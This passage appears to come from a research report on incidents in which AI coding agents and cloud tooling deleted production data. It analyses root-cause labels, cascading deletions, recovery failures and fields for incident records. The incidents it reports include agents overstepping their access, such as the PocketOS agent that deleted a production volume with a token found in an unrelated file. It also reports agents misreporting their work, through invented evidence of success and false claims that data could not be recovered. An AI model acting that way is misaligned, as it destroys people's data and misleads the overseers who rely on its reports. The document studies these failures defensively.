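Other accounts of the deletion name different causes. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes it to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, and Wang and colleagues label it "wrong target". All three fit the postmortem, but Fortune's version leaves out a step. With the incomplete state file on the new laptop, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed only the duplicates. The command became dangerous once the correct state file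 was in place. That file's earlier absence still contributed, because it led to the duplicates that Claude was trying to clean up.

### The July 2026 migration

The second incident has a weaker source. A developer described it on Reddit, and the most detailed account is a Russian news article based on that post, Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted on Supabase. The agent had permission to study the code, run commands and fix problems with the content and the database's structure.

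Prisma, the site's database toolkit, keeps a history of *migrations*, recorded changes to a database's structure. Older versions replay this history in a disposable *shadow database* to work out what structure it should produce. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). It usually creates this database itself, but hosting services often forbid that, and then the user has to supply the address of a database to use.

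The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production database's address for the shadow database. Prisma cleared the live database and started to rebuild it from an outdated migrations folder. The reset affected all 22 tables and removed almost 130 records about tools, 21 comparison configurations, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

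Antipov concludes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. This is plausible, but the command alone does not prove it. The agent may instead have known that the address led to production and misjudged the command's effect, because it did not take into account that Prisma wipes a shadow database. The short description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* states only which address the agent supplied and what Prisma did with it, so it does not depend on what the agent believed.

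The agent had information that could have prevented either mistake. The developer had connected it to the live database, and the tables contained real users and reviews. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the main and the shadow database. The agent could have compared the two addresses, looked up what the option does or created an empty local database for the comparison.

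The developer had given the agent unrestricted access to production and kept an outdated migrations folder, which did not cause the wipe but made the result worse. Antipov places most of the blame on the access, while Madden attributes such losses to the tools. Prisma has an interest in Madden's view, because his article promotes a new version that needs no shadow database. He still has a point, because removing the shadow database also removes the risk of entering the wrong address for it.

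### Rules for coding the error

Coders can classify these errors without deciding what the agent believed. They start with the value that determined where the command acted, such as an address, a path or a state file, and ask whether it was correct for the place where it appeared. One test is whether the project's owner would have left the value there if they had known what it pointed to.

- If the value was wrong and the agent had put it there, the agent *wrote a wrong configuration*. This includes options on a command line and files the agent wrote in an earlier session.
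- If the value was wrong and a person, a platform or another program had put it there, the agent *inherited a misleading configuration*. The same code applies if the value was right but nothing within the agent's reach showed what it pointed to.
- If the value was right and the agent could have found out what it pointed to, the agent *misread a correct configuration*.
- If the sources do not settle these points, the code is "unknown".

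The table applies the rules to five incidents. In the last, which Madden mentions briefly, an agent dropped 87 tables after a request to change one field.

| Incident | Value that determined the target | Who put it there | Right for its place? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Address of a database shared with the live application | Replit | No | Inherited |
| Wisp | Production address in the `.env` file of a working copy | Not the agent | No | Inherited |
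| July 2026 migration | Production address given as the shadow database | The agent | No | Wrote |
| DataTalks.Club | State file that listed the course platform | Grigorev supplied it and the agent unpacked it | Yes | Misread |
| 87 dropped tables | Production address in an `.env` file | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The DataTalks.Club case is the hardest to classify. The agent's mistake was running `terraform destroy` while an old state file that described production was active. A coder could reasonably say that the agent wrote a wrong configuration, since it had replaced another state file with this one. But the old file was accurate, and Grigorev needed it to manage the platform. A codebook could settle such cases with a rule that a correct file stays correct when an agent moves it, and coders could record the replacement as a contributing factor.

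The short report in the last row leaves open whether the error was in the configuration or in the agent's reading of it. If the owner deliberately kept the production address in `.env`, as may happen on a small project, the configuration was correct and an agent that could read the file misread it. If the owner thought the file held a test address, the agent was working from a misleading configuration.

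The repairs also differ by code. A tool can reject some of the wrong values an agent writes, such as a shadow address that matches the main one. Requiring the agent to list the affected resources before a deletion makes misreading less likely. For a misleading configuration, the more reliable repair is to keep production credentials out of the agent's environment, because even a careful agent may find no sign of the danger. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions with two models and found that in 64 of them the agent had already read output that showed the hazard. In the other 100 it had not, so reading the same output more carefully would not have helped.

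### Is "wrong target" a cause?

Wang and colleagues assigned "wrong target" more often than any other root cause to incidents with real-world harm. Their rule favors this label because they choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database, they apply the label even if the task was unclear. But saying that a production database was lost because the agent deleted the wrong database mostly restates what happened.

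A cause should be something an experimenter can remove without changing the rest of the situation. An experimenter can't remove "wrong target" directly. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident, they had to name a specific hazard, which was a test suite that used the production database. In the comparison version, they gave the tests a temporary database. For DataTalks.Club, the equivalent would be keeping the old state file out of the working folder.

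The label also predicts little about whether an agent will repeat an accident. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, differences between individual rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 18% for differences between root-cause labels. If each label stood for a single mechanism, incidents that share a label should behave more alike. The DataTalks.Club deletion did not recur when the incident was rebuilt and run in twelve sessions with two models. That is weak evidence against the reported cause, because with so few sessions the true rate could still be above 20%, and the rebuilt version may lack whatever led Claude to choose `terraform destroy` in the original session.

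Wang and colleagues tested a more specific claim, that the agent failed to recognize the danger. They added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. With this note, harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other four models caused harm in at most 62% of sessions. With a neutral note of the same length, the rates stayed between 83% and 98%. The models had repeated these incidents often, and not all involved a wrong target, but the result supports missing or unused information as a cause.

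"Wrong target" is still a useful description of a failure. It separates these accidents from attacks and from cases where an agent knowingly breaks a rule, and it applies to people as well. The Azure engineer's switch reached the wrong servers, but the main repair Microsoft listed for the storage outage was to make its tools release changes in small batches, which limits the damage from a wrong target without making the mistake less likely. An incident record should therefore list "wrong target" as the failure and have a separate field for the configuration error or other condition that led to it.

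## Deletions that spread beyond their target

A deletion aimed at the right target can still do too much damage, because removing one thing often removes others that belong to it or depend on it. Designers usually want this, since systems would otherwise fill up with orphaned data. It becomes dangerous when the person or agent giving the command does not know what else will be deleted.

### How one command removes more than it names

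In a database, references between records can spread a deletion. If a table of orders refers to a table of customers, the database normally refuses to delete a customer who still has orders. If the designer adds `ON DELETE CASCADE` to the reference, the database instead deletes the customer and all of their orders, then any records that refer to those orders through references with the same setting. A command to delete one customer can therefore also delete rows from tables that don't appear in the command.

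Cloud resources often own other resources. A customer's site may contain several products, each with its own databases, and deleting the site deletes them all.

On a disk, a deletion can spread through links. To delete a folder, a program deletes the files in it, does the same in each subfolder, and then removes the empty folder. But an entry that looks like a subfolder may be a link, such as a Windows *junction*, which points to a folder somewhere else. If the program treats the junction as an ordinary subfolder, it deletes the files in that other folder instead of removing only the junction.

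Extra copies of data do not always protect against deletion. A replica repeats every change to the original, including deletions, usually within moments, so that it can take over if a machine fails. A backup preserves an earlier state and survives deletion of the original, unless it is stored inside the deleted resource.

An incident record should list separately what the agent meant to delete, what the command deleted, and what was permanently lost. The second list includes the item named in the command, everything that disappeared with it, everything that disappeared with those things, and so on. An item is permanently lost if the command deleted it and no usable copy remains.

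### Three cloud deletions

Atlassian makes Jira, a tool for tracking work, and Confluence, a tool for sharing documents. In April 2022, it wanted to remove an old app from its customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion gave the team running the script the IDs of entire sites instead of those of the app (Atlassian, 2022). The API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever they referred to without a warning. The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

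Deleting each site deleted the customer's products with it. It also removed the web addresses and administrator contacts that Atlassian's support system used to identify customers, so most affected customers could not file a support request in the normal way. Atlassian keeps standby replicas that take over within about two minutes when a data center location fails, but it had to restore the deleted sites from backups.

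Nobody checked whether the identifiers referred to the type of thing requested. Reviewers had looked at how the script called the API, but not at the identifiers. A test in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, could not reveal the mistake because the identifiers did not exist there. An earlier run on 30 live sites had shown that the script worked, but it used a list made before the misunderstanding, so it did not test the identifiers in the next list.

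Atlassian's own accounts differ on one point. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quotes the company's chief technology officer, who wrote during the outage that the script had a recoverable deletion mode and a permanent one, and that staff had run it in the wrong mode. The later postmortem lists two problems, the wrong identifiers and the missing warning. A coder who read only the postmortem would miss the mode error, which explains why nobody could simply reverse the deletion.

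Nobody requested the deletion at UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces it to early 2023, when Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud, a group of machines reserved for one customer. They left one field blank, and the tool set a one-year term without their knowledge. After the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud. UniSuper's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

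This deletion also spread through ownership. The private cloud extended across two zones, separate locations meant to keep a service running if one fails, and the deletion removed the parts in both zones because they belonged to the same private cloud. The missing check was a notice to the customer, which Google sent before deletions that customers had requested but not before deletions its own system had started.

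An earlier joint statement, published in iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*, made the incident sound larger by referring to the deletion of UniSuper's "private cloud subscription". Google later said that only one of several private clouds was deleted and listed what survived, including UniSuper's account and its backups in Google Cloud Storage.

The third case began with a routine clean-up. Programs find DynamoDB, a database service from AWS, through DNS, the directory that translates internet names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program called the Planner, which regularly writes plans that assign machines to each name. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the others can continue if one fails. On the night of October 19, 2025, the following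 happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor applied the newest one everywhere and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's regional name in Northern Virginia with its old one.
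4. The clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use, and every address for that name disappeared from DNS.

The addresses depended on the plan, so this case resembles the deletion of dependent records in a database. The clean-up selected plans by age, since old plans are usually unused, but did not check at the moment of deletion whether the plan was in use. AWS attributes the failure to the race between the Enactors and promised to fix that race, but such a check would have prevented the deletion even with the race still present.

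Engineers had to repair DNS by hand, which took a little over two and a half hours. Other AWS services that depended on DynamoDB had problems into the afternoon. A record should list these problems as consequences of the outage and not count them in the deletion's reach, because the clean-up removed nothing from those services.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and vehicles. It stored its production database on a *volume*, a unit of disk space, at the hosting company Railway. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. About 30 hours later, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails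 fix that*.

According to Crane, the agent in the code editor Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 and working on a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It found a Railway API token, a password that programs use, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for managing web domains. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with Railway's backups of the volume.

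When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent may have made up this explanation afterward, but it fits the task, so "probably a staging volume" is a reasonable entry for the intended target. On that reading, the loss of the database was an action on the wrong target. The loss of the backups was spread, because deleting the right volume would also have deleted that volume's backups.

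Railway confirmed that the request was made and that the token could delete the volume. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped much. Web domains usually belong to the live service, so a token for managing them could have needed access to production anyway. None of the three token types Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of operation.

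The two accounts also differ on the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups in another location. He reported that the customer got all its data back, but did not say which copy Railway used.

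Later reports add errors. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that three months of data remained missing. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, so this was true when he wrote his post, but it contradicts Railway's later statement. The entry for permanent loss therefore needs a date as well as a source. The Deep Dive also found no public statement from Anthropic or Cursor.

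On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer used the same API request to delete the wrong one of two volumes and lost a production database. No agent was mentioned. In antjanlaban's forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The similar damage from a customer's mistake is good evidence that the platform's design contributed to the PocketOS incident.

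### The 48,000 files

The evidence for the second agent case is weaker because it comes from one developer's report, retold by news sites. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the deletion as alleged. The fullest description of the mechanism is in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which summarizes TechRadar's reporting and includes no reply from Anthropic.

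In September 2026 the developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data. The agent completed most of the work, but one job required it to rebuild a test environment that contained junctions to the live working files. A clean-up script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, entered them and deleted what it found. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the agent had written the script itself, and gives the developer's count of deleted files as 48,218. That is about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to do much about it.

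The script also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the project's files. Git normally keeps this history in a hidden folder inside the project, so a deletion that enters the project folder can destroy the history along with the files, much as deleting the PocketOS volume removed its backups. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"), also reports the loss of data that could have helped undo the changes. SC Media UK describes the file history as unrecoverable and mentions criticism on Reddit that the developer had no remote backup.

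A user of OpenAI's agent Codex reported a possibly similar case in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user had redirected personal folders to a second drive and lost about 240 gigabytes there. The deletion may have reached that drive through the redirected folders, but the agent was also moving files there at the user's request, so it may simply have used a wrong path.

### Recording the three quantities

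| Case | Meant to delete | Reached | Permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | An old app on 883 sites | All 883 sites and their contact details | At most five minutes of data |
| UniSuper | Nothing | One private cloud in two zones | Not stated |
| DynamoDB | Obsolete DNS plans | A plan in use and all addresses for one name | No data loss reported |
| PocketOS | Probably a staging volume | The production volume and its backups | Nothing, according to Railway |
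| Windows junctions | Contents of a test environment | About 48,000 live files and the Git data | Git history; unknown for the files |

None of the three columns can replace another. Atlassian's deletion reached far more than the junction script's did, but a much smaller proportion of what it reached was permanently lost. Ranking incidents by permanent loss alone would put PocketOS near the bottom, although its customers spent a Saturday without their reservations. A ranking by reach would leave out the backups that saved UniSuper.

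The first column is also the hardest to fill in when an agent made the deletion. Atlassian could ask its engineers what they had wanted to delete, but the coder has to infer an agent's intention from the task, the command and any reasons the agent gave beforehand, and should mark it as inferred.

### What safeguards would have changed

Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, disables a resource at once but keeps its data for a set period. It would have helped greatly at PocketOS. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume, and after the incident the company extended the delay to API requests and backups. Both changes matter, because delaying only the volume's deletion would have left the backups exposed. At UniSuper, service would still have been interrupted, but staff would have noticed while the private cloud still existed and could probably have switched it back on.

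Atlassian already had a recoverable mode that delayed permanent deletion, but the script did not use it. A delay offers little protection from a mistaken caller that can skip it, and an agent with a shell may well skip it to finish the job. Atlassian's main remedy was to forbid any deletion of customer data that bypasses the delay. In November 2022 it reported that it had also reduced the number of services able to delete anything.

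Delaying the deletion would have prevented the DynamoDB outage only if the old plan had stayed in force during the delay, giving an Enactor time to replace it. If the clean-up had disabled the plan immediately and erased it later, the addresses would still have vanished. In the case of the 48,000 files, the script could have moved the test environment to a holding folder on the same drive instead of deleting it. Moving a folder within a drive moves the junctions inside it without touching the files they point to.

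Users have also misunderstood delayed deletion. In meirelon's post, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the commands had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful command. Delayed deletion also helps little unless the owner can restore the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another customer reattached a volume that was waiting for deletion in July 2026 but could not read its files.

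Separate backups limit permanent loss, although they do not reduce how much a command can delete. UniSuper's backups survived in the same region as the deleted private cloud because they belonged to a different service. That separation would also have protected PocketOS from the single request the agent sent, but not from an agent that kept deleting, since the token covered everything in the account. To survive repeated deletions, backups need a credential that the agent cannot find, or a rule that prevents anyone from deleting them early. Railway's disaster backups were in another location, and nobody could alter Atlassian's backups during their 30-day retention period.

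A remote copy of the Git repository would have saved the history the developer had uploaded, but not untracked files or work not yet uploaded. The agent's credential for the copy should let it add new versions but not erase old ones. Backups would not have helped with DynamoDB, because AWS had lost a set of current addresses and no stored data.

A preview like the one Terraform normally shows could have helped at Atlassian. The engineers expected to delete an app, so a list headed "883 sites" might have alerted them. Previewing and deleting the sites in batches would have helped further. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then, and a pause after the first 50 would have spared most of them.

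For the junctions, the preview would have to show each file's real location. A simple list would have shown the live files under the test environment's path, where they would have looked safe to delete. The number of files might have revealed the problem, and a script can stop automatically if the count exceeds a preset limit.

Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete on its own, which is sensible because an agent that has decided to delete a volume may approve its own request. But if a person has to approve every deletion, they may start approving without reading the preview, so it makes sense to reserve this step for production data and for deletions with a large reach. No one requested UniSuper's deletion, so the equivalent of a preview would have been a notice to the customer before the term ended.

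Like the first Enactor's check in the DynamoDB failure, a preview can be correct when it is made but wrong by the time the deletion runs, if another person or agent changes the system in between. To prevent this, the delete command can accept only the exact list that somebody approved, and refuse to run if the list has changed.

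## Failures of detection and recovery

Backups and delayed deletion limit damage only if somebody notices the mistake in time and the restoration works. Cloud services often fail at these steps, even with spare machines, spare power and several copies of their data. Gunawi and colleagues explain such outages with a recovery chain, in which software or a person detects the fault, control passes to a backup (*failover*), and the backup works. If any link fails, the spare equipment does not help. They describe cases for each link but do not count them, so their study does not establish which link fails most often.

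### One failure at each link

A detection failure led to an outage of AWS's virtual disks on Monday, October 22, 2012. The week before, AWS had replaced a broken server that collected maintenance data, but the new address did not reach all of its internal DNS servers. As AWS (2012) explains, a reporting program on some storage machines kept trying to contact the old server and slowly used up memory. No alarm went off because the collection system tolerated missing data and AWS monitored total memory use on each machine, which normally varies so much that an accurate alarm is hard to set. Customers' disks began to freeze around 10 a.m. on Monday. Engineers did not find the cause until 3:10 p.m., partly because the surge of failovers obscured it.

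Failover also failed for some databases in that outage. AWS offers databases with a standby copy in another zone, and most standbys took over as intended. In some cases, though, the main database had lost contact with its standby shortly before its disk froze, and had accepted transactions that the standby never received. AWS's software then blocked the switch to the outdated copy. The block was a safety rule that kept these databases offline to protect their latest transactions, so a coder should not record it as a simple malfunction.

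GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the best-documented backup failure. GitLab.com, which hosts software projects, had a primary database and a secondary copy. Heavy load made the secondary fall behind, and engineers had to empty it and recopy everything from the primary. The copying program hung without printing anything useful. An engineer suspected leftover files and tried to empty the secondary's data directory again, but emptied the primary's by mistake, deleting about 300 GB. The program normally prints nothing useful while it waits for the primary to start sending data, but the documentation did not make this clear.

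GitLab had four possible sources for a restoration.

| Copy | Purpose | State when GitLab needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary database | Takeover if the primary failed | Engineers had emptied it to rebuild it |
| Daily database dump | Disaster recovery | No dump existed |
| Azure disk snapshots | Restoring whole disks | Never switched on for the database servers |
| Snapshots for staging | Copying production data for tests | Two existed, about 6 and almost 24 hours old |

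The daily dump had failed because the job used version 9.2 of the dump program on a version 9.6 database. The job emailed an error message each time, but the receiving server rejected the emails because they lacked the required authentication. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups, so nobody noticed. GitLab restored the six-hour-old snapshot, which existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a load test that afternoon. Copying it back took about 18 hours because the staging disks were cheap and slow.

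### Recovery that adds load

A program that gets no answer usually sends its request again. Retrying helps after a brief network fault, but it can keep an overloaded server overloaded. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model. A server can handle 35 requests per time step, customers send 30, and a client program repeats any request left unanswered for four steps.

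Suppose a surge leaves a queue of more than 140 requests. A new request then waits more than four steps, so the client sends it at least twice. Customers have gone back to sending 30 requests per step, but the repeats raise the load to about 60. The server can handle only 35, so the queue grows by about 25 per step. Without the repeats, the server would have spare capacity for five requests per step and would clear a queue of 140 in 28 steps.

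A storm of this kind hit AWS's virtual disks on April 21, 2011. AWS stores each disk's data on several machines. If a machine loses contact with the one that holds a copy of its data, it treats that machine as failed and searches for space to make a new copy, which AWS calls re-mirroring. Customers cannot use the disk until the system has chosen the main copy.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), engineers mistakenly sent traffic onto a low-capacity backup network, which cut many storage machines off from one another. After AWS reversed the change, these machines all searched at once for space to copy their data and soon used up what was free. They kept retrying with too little delay, and the volume of attempts triggered a rare bug that crashed some machines, so even more disks needed new copies. Requests to create disks also piled up and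 filled a thread pool shared by all zones in the region, which spread the failure beyond the original zone.

The cluster kept getting worse until 11:30 a.m., when engineers found a way to stop the futile searches. That fix slowed the repair, because the machines then had more trouble finding the new storage that staff had physically moved from elsewhere in the region. AWS was still restoring disks three days later, and it could not restore 0.07% of the disks in the zone to a consistent state.

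A *metastable failure* is one that persists after its trigger is gone because the system's own behavior sustains it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for these failures, which engineers had known under many names. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) identified 21 clear or plausible cases, including the 2011 storm, in hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained 11 of them. In over half of the 21 cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests.

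Huang and colleagues attribute at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to metastable failures, but *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), whose authors work for a very large cloud company, describes such failures as rare. Metastable failures can be rare overall and still cause this share of major outages, because ordinary safeguards end most failures before they become major outages. Huang and colleagues' count is approximate because they relied on their own judgment where a report was vague.

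Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Brooker (2021), call the sustaining loop the root cause because many different triggers can start it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that self-sustaining overload, the usual account of these loops, describes a symptom. In their view, the cause is a set of components whose self-stabilizing actions disturb one another, together with a schedule that favors the disturbance. In their model, serving original requests before retries can end a retry storm without turning customers away. They also report a case with no lasting overload, in which the number of active servers kept oscillating. An incident record can accommodate both views with one field for the trigger and another for whatever kept the failure going.

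### Where automated recovery stalls

*An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues) examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs large language models for customers. Automatic monitoring detected 115 of them (74%) before a customer complained, but people did most of the recovery work. The table counts the first action that worked in each incident.

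| Action | Incidents | Detected automatically | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after a person had checked | 75 | 61 | Human decision |
| Urgent change to code or configuration | 44 | 29 | Manual |
| More capacity | 15 | 8 | Manual |
| Restart | 14 | 12 | Partly automated |
| Rerouting traffic | 7 | 5 | Partly automated |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 0 | Human decision |

Automation played a part in the recovery from only 21 incidents (13%). In nearly half of all incidents, the problem passed by itself, and the bottleneck was a person deciding that no action was needed. Including these incidents also raises the monitoring's detection rate, which was 67% (54 of 81) among incidents that needed action. The mix of actions differs from that at Microsoft Teams, where rollback was the most common mitigation, but the two studies also use different categories.

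The study reports a time to mitigation of "up to 49 hours". This figure is the 75th percentile for May, not the maximum, so about a quarter of that month's incidents took at least that long. The monthly medians were between six and eight hours.

Some decisions are easy to automate. For one customer, automatically keeping long connections alive cut the rate of timeout errors from 2.72% to 0.01%. The choice between waiting, restarting and changing the code is harder to automate, because a wrong repair can cause a new failure. A coding agent with access to production can make that choice in seconds, without anyone checking the diagnosis.

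### Errors that agents miss

In *Failure as a Process* (July 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues measured how long coding agents continue after a mistake. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests, and combined seven models with three programs that run them as agents. Of 3,843 completed runs, they kept those on the 89 tasks for which every combination had a result. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for the timing labels, although starting from the same draft may have raised both figures.

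The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The *decisive error*, the mistake that determined the failure, came at a median of step 7. The *point of no return*, the step after which the agent never recovered, came at a median of about step 12. Among the runs that showed a visible sign of failure, the first sign came at a median of about step 16.

Zhao and colleagues measured the interval within each run and found that agents had a median of one step to correct themselves, although subtracting the medians above suggests five. In 39% of the failures the agent had no steps to do so, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten. The delay of about nine steps between the decisive error and the first visible sign is also a difference between medians, so it may not be typical of a single run.

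In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and discovered the mistake only at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. The GitLab engineer had made the opposite mistake, taking a program's normal lack of output for a fault. The annotators put the point of no return at step 6, but the agent could presumably have moved the finished pages into the repository even at step 23. The label therefore shows that an agent did not recover, but not that recovery was impossible.

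Visible warnings were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). The agent responded to at least one warning while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successes but only 37% of the failures. Harder tasks may explain part of this gap. Having a second model watch the agent helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading each run up to a certain step, recognized at most 29% of the runs that had already passed the point of no return and flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point.

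All of these were benchmark runs in disposable environments, so their failures are demonstrated failures, not incidents. "Failure" here means only that the final state did not pass the tests. The models date from 2025, so the rates do not describe the agents now in use.

### Silent failures in one running system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, offers evidence from daily use. Wu runs a personal assistant, built on language models, that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results by chat message. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator still looked normal. Wu sorted them into five classes by how the error escaped notice:

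- *Quirks of the environment* (one incident, plus six smaller events). A text-processing tool on macOS stopped at an invalid character and took a monitoring script down with it for seven days.
- *Wrong design assumptions* (four). A program looked for a settings file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days. The tests passed because they assumed the same wrong layout.
- *Swallowed or diluted errors* (five). An exhausted quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", because each program in the chain had dropped part of the message.
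- *Fabrication* (four). Error messages got into a store of notes, and a model turned them into a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened.
- *Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools* (eight). Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because macOS denied access. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, whose empty output the system recorded as normal.

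The silent failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks by the end of the study. The tests did poorly partly because the study selected silent incidents, and an error that a test had caught would not have become one.

These cases come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and the system is mostly not a coding agent, so the shares may be quite different elsewhere. Wu and Claude wrote the postmortems and assigned the classes without independent coders. Claude also helped build the system and drafted the paper. Failures still silent in June are missing, so the longest silence may exceed 60 days. The cases are still useful for showing how failures happen. For example, a coding agent that takes a blocked tool's empty output for a clean result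 would be misled in the same way.

### False success and harmful repairs

In 26% of the failed runs in the benchmark study, the agent falsely claimed results or completion and supported the claim with invented evidence. The fabrication usually began at or after the point of no return, so it mostly hid failures that already existed. Ordinary code can also hide failures. In Wu's system, a weekly review job failed to get an answer from its model and sent out leftover headings instead, but its status file always recorded that the model had done the work.

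In 24% of the failures, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps. In a disposable container this only wastes computing time, but on a live system each mistaken repair can add damage, as it did at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Wu describes a milder case in which five successive fixes failed, though copying one file would have solved the problem.

An agent can also misstate whether data can be restored, as Replit's did when it ruled out a rollback that worked. At DataTalks.Club, according to Rootly, Claude told Grigorev that his database was gone. This was true of the live database, and Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* adds that the automated snapshots had disappeared too. But besthub.dev, which retells his account, reports that AWS still held a snapshot that customers could not see. An agent can check only the copies it can access,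 so even an honest and careful agent may wrongly conclude that data is lost. Wrongly stating that a backup exists is more dangerous before a deletion, because it may persuade the user to approve the deletion.

### Timestamps and recovery fields

Wu argues that reports on agent incidents should include how long a failure went undetected and who noticed it. They should also give the times when harm began, stopped and ended, and the result of each recovery attempt. GitLab's postmortem provides nearly all of this information. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

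| Field | GitLab, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Harmful action | January 31, about 23:30: an engineer emptied the primary's data directory |
| Point of no return | The same moment, for changes made since 17:20 |
| Noticed, and by whom | Shortly afterwards, by the same engineer |
| Damage stopped | A second or two after the engineer noticed |
| Recovery attempts | Secondary and daily dumps unusable; snapshot from 17:20 worked |
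| Service restored | February 1, about 18:00 |
| Permanently lost | Database changes after 17:20, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new users |
| Other faults found | Daily dumps had been failing; start date unknown |

Here the point of no return is the moment after which no surviving copy could restore everything. This definition depends on which copies survived, not on how well anyone responded, so it avoids the weakness of the benchmark label. If it is unclear which copies survived, the entry should be "unknown".

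Each fault needs its own detection time. The engineer noticed the deletion almost at once, but the backups had been failing for an unknown period, and a single detection time would hide that difference. The postmortem also gives two conflicting end times for the period of lost changes, 00:00 and 23:30. The coder should note both, though 23:30 fits the rest of the timeline better.

For an agent, the record needs four more fields: the first output that revealed the error and whether the agent acted on it, any report of success and whether it was true, each attempted repair with its effect and who approved it, and each statement about recoverability with the outcome. For DataTalks.Club, the repair field would contain `terraform destroy`, which Grigorev allowed and which added damage. The recoverability field would contain Claude's statement that the database was gone and the fact that AWS restored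 it about 24 hours later.

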